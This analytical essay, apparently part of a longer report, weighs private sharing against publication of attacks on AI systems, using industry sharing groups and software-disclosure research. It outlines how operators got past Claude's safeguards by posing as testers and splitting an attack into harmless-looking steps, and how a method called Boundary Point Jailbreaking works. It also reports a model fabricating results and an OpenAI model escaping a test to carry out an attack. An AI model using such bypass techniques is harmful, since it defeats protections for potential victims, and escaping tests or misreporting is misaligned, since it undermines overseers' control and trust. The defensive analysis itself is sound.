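In the Fable case, the government's unexplained appeal to national security couldn't be checked. Sacks's claim that the jailbreak exposed Mythos's abilities was testable, because it implied that weaker models would fail at the same task. Anthropic ran that comparison and found that weaker models succeeded. The Commerce Department's own testing centre could settle the matter by repeating the comparison and publishing the scores without the prompts. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely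 strong, but those tests don't show whether weaker models can do the task.

The Pentagon's reason could also be tested in principle. Reviewers with security clearance could give the removed reports to a capable model and check whether it worked out anything damaging that no single report contained. Outsiders can't yet run a comparable test on the cryptography findings. They can judge the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat only after the details are published, when it will be too late to object to the delay.

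## The case for sharing privately and not publishing

Supporters of private sharing want warnings to reach people who can act on them, such as developers whose systems have the same weakness and organisations the attackers have targeted. They consider this more important than letting voters and journalists check an official's reasons, which is useful but doesn't stop an attack. The public would get a short summary or nothing.

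A company can give a fuller account of an attack to a small audience than to the public. For example, the invented company's email assistant obeyed instructions hidden in invoices. The company's redacted public report left out the exact wording of those instructions and the 48-hour rule that caught the attack. The company could send both to the makers of rival assistants, who could search their own logs the same day. It could also write to them before its staff were sure who was responsible, because a mistake in a private email is easier to correct than a false public accusation.

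Companies are also likely to be franker in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a serious event, usually because a law requires it. Companies would tell a sharing group less if joining it could trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they would have to obey any such law. The argument is still plausible, especially for foiled attempts, which a company can easily keep to itself.

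### How trusted circles work

In the United States, the usual trusted circle is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which serves one industry, such as banking. A member that spots an attack reports it to the centre. Staff can remove the member's name, mark who may see the report, and pass it on so that other members can look for the same traces.

As of February 2026 there was no information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, although President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for one in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said a draft plan was still going through government and there was no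 timeline. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres could do the job.

For now, the main circle for the largest AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum. In June 2026 it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out the terms in March 2025. Members can share three kinds of information with one another:

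- flaws in models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning
- threats, including suspected attackers and their technical traces
- worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon

The Forum deliberately keeps its scope narrow and focuses on large-scale dangers such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Recipients can use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving their detection systems or repairing their own flaws. On paper, a company can't use a rival's jailbreak report to build a more competitive product. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

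Members of the Frontier Model Forum seem to use its private sharing channel. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It described no particular attack that a shared warning had stopped, and it gave no counts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share.

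### Rivals working together against distillation

The public learned through a leak to Bloomberg that rivals were exchanging distillation reports through the Forum. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

Private sharing suits distillation cases fairly well. The same proxy services resell several companies' models, so a suspicious payment card number found by one company could be useful to another within hours, but the public has no use for it.

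But the companies sharing these details are competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. FDD (2026) notes that the agencies made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices, which has left AI companies cautious. Reports about distillation come close to that exception because they describe customers and their usage.

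Suppose three AI companies privately agree that a reseller is a front for distillers, and each closes the reseller's account. If they are right, they may have stopped three campaigns at once, but if they are wrong, an honest business loses most of its suppliers in a week and may never find out who accused it or why. Publishing the criteria for such bans would give the reseller something to appeal against.

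In June, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Meserole also asked when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it voluntarily (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Justice Department and the FTC have also opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations among competitors.

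Governments and AI developers each have information the other lacks. A developer can see thousands of linked accounts and what they asked the model, while an intelligence agency might know who runs them. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) worries that knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous AI capabilities will stay classified, where developers can't use it. Hersman describes the dispute over Fable 5 as a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went along, and calls for a permanent channel between them.

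### The Claude espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

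Claude would normally refuse to help with such an attack, so the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also built software that divided the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked harmless on its own. A job might be to list the services on a network or to check whether a password worked. Because the operators had to get past Claude's safeguards, the case is a manipulation attempt as well as a misuse of AI.

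A human operator chose a target, and Claude started scanning it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and, once a person had approved, breaking in. The person's part took two to ten minutes. Claude later spent two to six hours searching a stolen database, and a person then took up to 20 minutes to decide what to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work.

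Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about seven weeks after those ten days ended, and gave no reason in the report for the wait.

Anthropic's report explained each stage of the attack but contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. He also thought it gave outsiders little way to check its conclusions.

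Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failures. Without them, she argued, defenders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. Anthropic had partly addressed this by estimating how much of the work humans did and showing where they approved the next step, but it hadn't provided examples that would let anyone check the estimate.

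Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the public.

Private sharing can also protect organisations that don't receive the information themselves. A chemical manufacturer probably has no agreement with Anthropic, but it may buy its security software from a company that does. If that company adds the server addresses to its product, it can protect thousands of customers who have never heard of the attack. Beaumont's complaint applies most strongly to organisations whose suppliers weren't given the information, and only Anthropic knows which suppliers were.

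Klein didn't say what harm publication would have done. The attackers had known since the September bans that Anthropic had detected them, so they had weeks to abandon their servers. The servers' old addresses could still have helped an overlooked victim find a past break-in. Anthropic might have had one fairly good reason to withhold them. It found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, so investigators may still have been watching live intrusions in November. That would justify a delay, after which Anthropic could have published the list.

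Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something of their own. "So they did want to be seen," she told CyberScoop, suggesting that the attack might have been a message to Washington. If she was right, Anthropic delivered the message by publishing its report, and warning the victims privately would have denied the attackers that publicity. The operators posed as testers, but this doesn't show whether they minded Anthropic finding out, because they needed that story to get Claude to cooperate either way.

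### Nine months in one report

Anthropic timed its next large collection of cases differently. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covered activity that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The delay before publication therefore ranged from less than two weeks for an attack stopped in late August to nine months for one stopped in early December.

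One of the cases weakens Saade's theory. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage also used Claude to attack more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Spies from two countries may have chosen an American model simply because it worked well. Anthropic also said that criminals and lone individuals now used much the same methods as the 2025 group.

Publishing in batches lets readers compare cases. A report that covers a state agency, a criminal gang and a lone activist can show that a sophisticated attack is no longer a sign of a government behind it, which separate announcements might not make clear. Batches also make it harder for attackers to work out from the publication date when a company noticed them. Anthropic included more technical detail than in 2025, such as the names of the Russian group's malware, an operator's online handle and a web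 domain that impersonated the French police.

The long wait had drawbacks, though. Part of the Russian operation used hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had published a report on the method in July, so its readers could take precautions two months before Anthropic's report came out. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such attacks are.

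Most of the report is about people misusing Claude to harm others, but one section covers distillation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude since February. People affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest operation, which at its peak sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

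Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. Those customers hadn't agreed to send their data to an American company. If the accusation is true, only publication could have warned them, because no trusted circle includes them, Anthropic has no list of their names, and the two accused companies had no incentive to tell them.

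### Who is outside the circle

Private sharing also misses people other than customers. A small business that builds a product on someone else's model depends on its supplier to pass the warning on. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, so a European developer such as Mistral must depend on its own contacts or on whatever the Forum publishes. SpaceXAI isn't a member either. The Forum planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which would help SpaceXAI sooner than it would help a hiring platform.

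Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who is using it and can't pass a private warning on to every user. Some of these developers are among the Chinese companies accused of distillation, such as Moonshot, and nobody would expect OpenAI to send them its detection methods.

The model-hosting site Hugging Face had a related problem in July 2026, when the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked it from using them to analyse a break-in. It switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A week later, OpenAI revealed that one of its models had escaped from a test and carried out the attack. No human attacker was involved, so the case is only a comparison. Hugging Face soon helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports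 that Nvidia considered too much of AI security closed and hard for the wider community to use.

Private sharing deprives academics of data as well as warnings. If they never see real attacks, they may spend years studying ones that attackers don't use. They also can't check the claims of the companies that share privately. Nathan Lambert was able to check Anthropic's figures on distillation because Anthropic had published them.

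Each person added to the circle is another possible leak. If every member had a 1% chance of leaking a given report (an invented figure), a circle of six would leak about 6% of its reports, and a circle of 120 about 70%. This helps explain why members would share their most sensitive information only in a small circle. A company could share the general technique with a large circle, but it should assume that the attackers will read it too.

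### What outside researchers may say

Outside researchers sometimes join private sharing arrangements through a bug bounty. They report their findings voluntarily, unlike attackers whose attempts are detected, but their case shows how a company can restrict sharing when it controls both the reporting channel and the right to publish. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks that got biological-weapons help from its ChatGPT agent put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who found that the same jailbreak worked on a rival's model would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the rival. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 has no such restriction.

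Many companies have no private channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public way to report one. Another ten companies ran private bounties that only invited researchers could see.

The same study gives acceptance rates of 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks, but these are percentages of the policies that mentioned each issue, not of all 264 companies. Fourteen policies mentioned prompt injection, and ten of them accepted reports of it. Eleven mentioned jailbreaking, and three of them accepted reports of it.

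| | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share of mentions | Share of all 264 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 4% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1% |

The last column probably understates how many companies would read such a report, since most policies don't mention AI and some companies take jailbreak reports through a separate channel. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning makes sense for a rude answer, but much less for one that helps someone build a weapon. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and the large developers have changed some of theirs since.

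Researchers have little reason to stay quiet if a company won't accept their reports. Anyone who wants private sharing to replace publication therefore has to give people outside the sharing group somewhere to send what they find.

### What aviation keeps confidential

Aviation provides the strongest precedent for confidential sharing. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ground on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the danger.

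The US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it so that the regulator doesn't learn who reported what. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

NASA then removes the names and publishes reports in a database that anyone can search, and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter. This system supports the argument that people are franker when they don't fear punishment, but it only weakly supports withholding reports from the public.

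In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a similar system for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify anyone affected. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and other guidance. No single company would control its findings. Its supporters have mainly focused on AI agents that misbehave without an attacker, but the same process could handle a foiled prompt injection.

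| Circle | Who takes part | What they report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | General briefs and progress updates |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | AI companies and government | Threats to and from AI | Undecided |
| SAFE (proposed) | Open to many kinds of organisation | Incidents and near misses | Tests, detection rules and guidance |
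| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and others | Mistakes and near misses | Reports without names |

Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but if a report described someone stealing encrypted reasoning from a leading model, most readers could narrow the victim down to three or four companies. SAFE could delay such reports or combine several into one, but some detail would be lost.

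A pilot's near miss also differs from an attack on an AI system because it normally has no adversary behind it. NASA can describe a confusing chart in full without worrying that someone will use the description to cause a crash. An AI company that describes a successful prompt injection in the same detail has to assume some readers will try it.

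## Does publication cause more attacks than it prevents? Evidence from software security

Software security has dealt with this problem for decades. Publishing a flaw in a program warns its users but also tells attackers where to look. Researchers have measured some of the effects. Publication seems to make attacks happen sooner and reach more targets. It is much less clear whether it increases the total damage, because the studies count attacks and don't measure the harm they do.

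### From secrecy to deadlines

For years, people who found a software flaw often told the company that made the software and let it decide when to publish. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

Others preferred full disclosure, which means telling everyone at once. They posted details to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code and before the vendor had a fix. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, they often did this because they saw no other way to make a vendor act.

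Disclosure deadlines were a compromise. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw. CERT/CC can shorten the 45 days if attackers are already using the flaw, and extend them if a fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

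Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability. If the fix arrives in time, the team publishes details 30 days after it, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, unless the vendor has promised a fix within another 14 days, in which case the details come out by day 120.

By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported. Since the team introduced the 14-day extension in 2015, vendors have fixed about one flaw in eight during those extra two weeks, which suggests that some work to the deadline. Project Zero also credits its policy with making one vendor respond 40% faster. That is the team's own account, but *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites an earlier analysis of CERT/CC's records that also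 found that vendors released fixes sooner when disclosure came early.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw before describing it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The main purpose was to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. For example, a chipmaker might fix its driver while the phone makers that use the chip don't know there is a fix to include in their next update.

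The trial was still running in November 2026. An entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the team told Apple about a flaw in "Image Frameworks" on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January. Project Zero has argued that such notices hardly help attackers, because everyone knows that large programs contain flaws.

AI has weakened that argument. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who knew only roughly what a flaw was about when his AI agents found a working exploit for it, before the public fix. He was writing about open-source software, where an agent can read all the code. An entry that says "Image Frameworks" gives an agent much less information, but a vague description may no longer be safe.

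### Counting attacks before and after publication

Arora and colleagues used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users, so almost any traffic to them is suspicious. They picked 328 flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

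In the paper's simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and fixing a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Those figures include an arithmetic mistake. Daily attacks on published but unfixed flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation treats this as a rise. Correcting the mistake using the paper's own averages cuts the effect of publication to about 0.27 attacks a day and eliminates the benefit of a fix. Most of the remaining effect comes from one steep drop in attacks on secret flaws, and that drop has a very wide margin of error.

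The mistake doesn't affect the paper's regressions. In one of them, which tracks each flaw over time, publication adds 0.11 attacks a day and a fix adds another 0.17. Attackers may well have learned from the fixes. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no fix and 16 days after when there was one.

In another regression, which also accounts for how long a flaw has been public, fixing a known flaw reduces attacks by an estimated 31 a day. That estimate is hard to believe, because the flaws averaged less than one attack a day. The study is therefore decent evidence that attacks rise after publication, but poor evidence about how much they rise or how a fix affects them.

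Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, reported a far larger increase. They studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it, using data from 11 million computers with Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched old download records to see when those files first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers already knew about the flaw.

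They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. But Conficker, a worm that exploited one of the other three, infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected.

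Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. They counted new variants of malicious files, though, not victims. Attackers can produce many variants by repackaging the same exploit, and they have more reason to do so once antivirus software recognises the original. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging explained the whole increase, and thought other attackers were probably copying exploits that had already worked.

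Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws whose finders told everyone at once with flaws whose finders told vendors or security companies first, using 2.4 billion alerts recorded by intrusion detection systems at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. When finders told everyone at once, attacks began sooner, reached more firms and ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same in both groups.

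Writing for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra took the early end as a sign that firms had put defences in place faster, and they warned against concluding that limited disclosure is better. Their explanation is plausible, but the same number of attacks can do more harm if they reach more firms, because a company's first break-in probably does more harm than the tenth attempt against a company that has already been hit. Full disclosure also had a greater effect when many other flaws were coming out, perhaps because attackers knew that security staff were busy.

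### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | What the researchers counted | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Attempts against decoy computers | Secret, published and fixed flaws | More attempts after publication, by an uncertain amount |
| Bilge and Dumitras | New malicious files | The same 18 flaws before and after disclosure | Up to 100,000 times as many |
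| Mitra and Ransbotham | Security alerts at 960 firms | Full and limited disclosure | Earlier attacks on more firms, with a similar total |

An increase of 100,000 times and an unchanged total can both be right, because Bilge and Dumitras compared the periods before and after publication, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of publishing. Attackers eventually learn about the flaw either way, so the unchanged total is evidence about when to publish, not whether to publish. Bilge and Dumitras also looked only at flaws that attackers had already chosen to exploit, while most of the flaws that Arora and colleagues picked at random attracted no attacks.

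The larger problem is that a count of attacks says little about how many succeed. Arora and colleagues include a formula that shows why:

successful attacks = k·n·(1 − θ)

Here k is the number of attempts, n is the share of computers that have the flaw, and θ (theta) is the share of users who have installed the fix. Suppose a flaw is secret, half of all computers have it, and nobody has a fix. If attackers make 100 attempts, 50 succeed. If publication raises the number of attempts to 400 and 90% of users install the fix, 20 succeed. If only half install it, 100 succeed.

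A study that counted attempted attacks would report the same fourfold increase in both cases, even though publication helped in one and did harm in the other. In this invented example, publication reduces successful attacks only if more than 75% of users install the fix. Whether publication helps therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders act, which none of the three studies measured directly.

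### From a published fix to a working attack

Attackers can compare a program before and after a fix to work out what was wrong with it, which used to take skill and time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collects several earlier measurements. In one, 3,164 of 75,807 flaws had public exploit code. The code appeared after a median of two days, but the mean was 91 days because some of it came out much later. In another, attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting flaws disclosed in 2023.

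In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now considers zero a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time between a fix and an attack. If that is right, the 30 days after a fix protect few people and may give users a false sense of safety while attackers study the new code.

Many open-source projects also publish the fix before they announce the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on using AI to turn fixes into exploits, examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub. For 97.1% of them, developers had added the fix to the public code before the flaw was officially published, with a median gap of 18 days. An attacker whose AI tools check every change could have more than two weeks' head start on defenders who wait for the announcement.

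*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that faster tools for finding software flaws haven't yet produced a matching rise in attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. The number of flaws these firms disclosed then more than doubled relative to the number disclosed by Chinese technology firms, which had no access.

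Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If every disclosure invited attacks, that number should have risen along with disclosures. Public exploit code did increase, roughly in proportion to disclosures, but Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that offer the best return.

This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The firms also fixed flaws as quickly as before, so the result supports publishing flaws that companies can repair, but it provides little evidence about publishing flaws that nobody can fix yet.

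Mosk's figures also show that attackers are often exploiting a flaw by the time it is published. By late October 2026, attackers had exploited 221 of the Glasswing firms' flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. They were already exploiting 57% of those 221 by the day of publication. For most other firms the share was 41%, and the median gap between publication and the first evidence of an attack was 17 days. Publication can't have alerted attackers who were already exploiting a flaw, although it may have alerted others.

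### Is 90 days too long or too short?

Silvanovich calls the repair times that the 90-day policy encouraged "clearly insufficient". Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Project Zero will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) adds a 45-day limit for less serious flaws to the company's coming 30-day limit for serious ones. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

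But people still have to check reports, and test and deliver repairs. CERT/CC says even 45 days can be tough for a large organisation, and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. The workload is also growing. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that open-source maintainers will face 30-day deadlines too, and many of them are volunteers. The Glasswing firms kept up with the extra work, but they are among the richest software companies and had an exceptionally good model to help them.

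Some repairs take far longer than 30 days however hard people work. Project Zero has extended its deadline for only 10 flaws or groups of flaws. The longest case, at 216 days, was Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

Shorter deadlines will probably be missed more often, so more flaws will be published without a fix. Project Zero has long maintained that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because turning one of its reports into a reliable attack takes a lot of work. But its November announcement implies that AI has made much of that work easier. A 30-day limit may still be right, since a flaw that stays secret for 90 days is also more dangerous than it used to be, but Project Zero can no longer rely on the argument that missed deadlines do little harm.

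### From flaws to attacks

These deadlines all apply to flaws that, as far as anyone knows, attackers haven't used. Once someone detects a real attack, software security organisations tend to publish sooner. CERT/CC lists evidence of active exploitation among its reasons for early release, and Google gives vendors 7 days instead of 90.

Google's Project Zero has made exceptions to its 7-day standard for flaws already under attack. Four of its ten extensions were for such flaws, and the team lists three of those at around 100 days. OpenAI's 64-day wait after it stopped the July campaign still looks long compared with the 7-day standard. The comparison is only partly fair, because Google's rule covers the flaw and doesn't require anyone to name the attacker or explain how they were caught. The rule is a precedent for disclosing the target and general technique of an attack on an AI system,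 but not for disclosing attribution or detection methods.

The software studies probably understate how often attackers would copy an AI attack after reading an account of it. Mosk found that attackers had exploited only about 1.4 to 2.4% of published software flaws, depending on the group of firms. An account of a real attack, by contrast, shows that somebody thought the technique was worth using and, if the attack succeeded, that it works. Bilge and Dumitras suspected that attackers preferred to copy this kind of proven exploit.

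Madhavapeddy's experience is also a warning for companies that plan to publish redacted accounts. Even if a company leaves out the exact wording and mentions only "hidden instructions in invoices", an attacker could ask a model to write a hundred versions and try them all. A company that needs to protect a technique until it has a fix may have to leave out even the general description and publish only the fact of the attack and advice for users.

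On the other hand, a company that runs its own model can protect all its customers at once, because they have nothing to install. In the formula above, θ could jump from zero to nearly one in a day. The main danger of publishing software flaws is that many users are slow to update. The company would avoid that danger, but only if it has a repair that works.

### What attackers do after exposure

The software studies track flaws, so they offer only indirect evidence about how a particular group of attackers reacts to being exposed. Ransbotham and Mitra say attackers drop an attack that has stopped working and move on to other flaws. Project Zero says the risk of getting caught rises quickly once a flaw is public, so capable attackers often prefer one that is still secret. In both accounts, exposure deprives attackers of a technique but doesn't make them stop attacking.

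The AI cases fit this pattern, though they are only anecdotes. Distillers replaced banned accounts within hours. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both right about Moonshot, people working for it targeted OpenAI's models months after Anthropic publicly named the company, so publicity didn't deter them. Publicity may still have made the company more careful or persuaded others not to start, but outsiders couldn't see either effect.

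AI companies such as OpenAI could study this themselves by comparing how soon distillers come back after a public report and after a silent ban, and how they change their methods. Companies tend to publish their most striking cases, whose operators may be unusually persistent, so for a fair comparison they would need to choose at random which of the more ordinary campaigns to publish.

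## Can an attack on an AI model be fixed before publication?

A disclosure deadline makes sense only if the delay leads to a fix. In software it usually does, which is why vendors meet nearly all of Project Zero's deadlines. A fix is less certain for AI models, because many attacks exploit behaviour the model has learned rather than a mistake in its code.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe discussed the publication of AI research in general. They warned against assuming that it helps defenders more than attackers, as publishing software flaws often does. Lohn and Hoffman looked at attacks on the models themselves in *Securing AI* (2022), a report for the Georgetown think tank CSET. They found that patches often fix only part of the vulnerability, and that they can be expensive or make the model perform worse. They wanted disclosures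 to emphasise mitigations (ways of limiting the damage) over patches.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

A programmer who finds a bug can usually correct the faulty lines of code and check that the old attack no longer works. A chatbot's refusal to help build a bomb has no such lines behind it, because the chatbot learned an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer from training examples. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), better data can make that boundary more precise, but no model generalises perfectly, so attackers can always find places where it fails.

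A model trained to refuse a dangerous request presented as a scene in a novel may still answer the same request presented as a museum caption. Bieringer and colleagues note that attackers often have dozens or even hundreds of ways to compute a harmful change to an input, so each new defence tends to prompt a search for the cases it misses. They conclude that some reported flaws may have no fix, which leaves the usual embargo without a clear purpose.

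In May 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He adapted the reasoning that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show the limits of what mathematicians can prove from a finite set of rules.

The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but it gives attackers no way to find one. It also leaves open whether a developer can block the particular technique it has just caught, which is what matters when a company sets an embargo. Vassilev's goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can spend. By that standard, a company could treat a technique as fixed once a working variant is too expensive for copycats, even if an intelligence agency could afford one.

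### Google's case against jailbreak deadlines

Google thinks that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, so it rejects disclosure programmes for them and relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these tools: the thumbs-down button, which lets a user label an answer as unsafe, and a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google warns that it may not act. Neither let them describe how the jailbreak worked.

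If Google is right about how long repairs take, many 60-day or 90-day embargoes would expire while the jailbreak still worked. That is a good reason not to promise a fix by a certain date, but a much weaker reason to turn reports away, because a company can search its logs for people using a technique before it knows how to block it.

Anthropic fixed Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which gives some support to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. But Anthropic reported its success rate of over 99% for one technique, so the figure doesn't show how well the new classifier would block a determined attacker's variations.

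The longer record supports both sides. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts to break one of Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours. They found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute published a stronger attack method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

When a model refuses a request, the attacker normally can't tell how close the request came to succeeding. The institute's researchers addressed this by distorting a batch of forbidden requests until some got through. They used the share that got through as a score and tried to keep it high while gradually removing the distortion. This produced a jailbreak that worked on undistorted text.

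In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. In July it found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in GPT-5.6 Sol, again within hours, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). These findings suggest that Google is right about jailbreaks as a whole, since developers will have to keep repairing their safeguards indefinitely. They don't show that Anthropic's January defence failed, because both models were OpenAI's. But a company deciding whether to publish one technique only needs to block that technique and its close variants, and on that question Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better argument.

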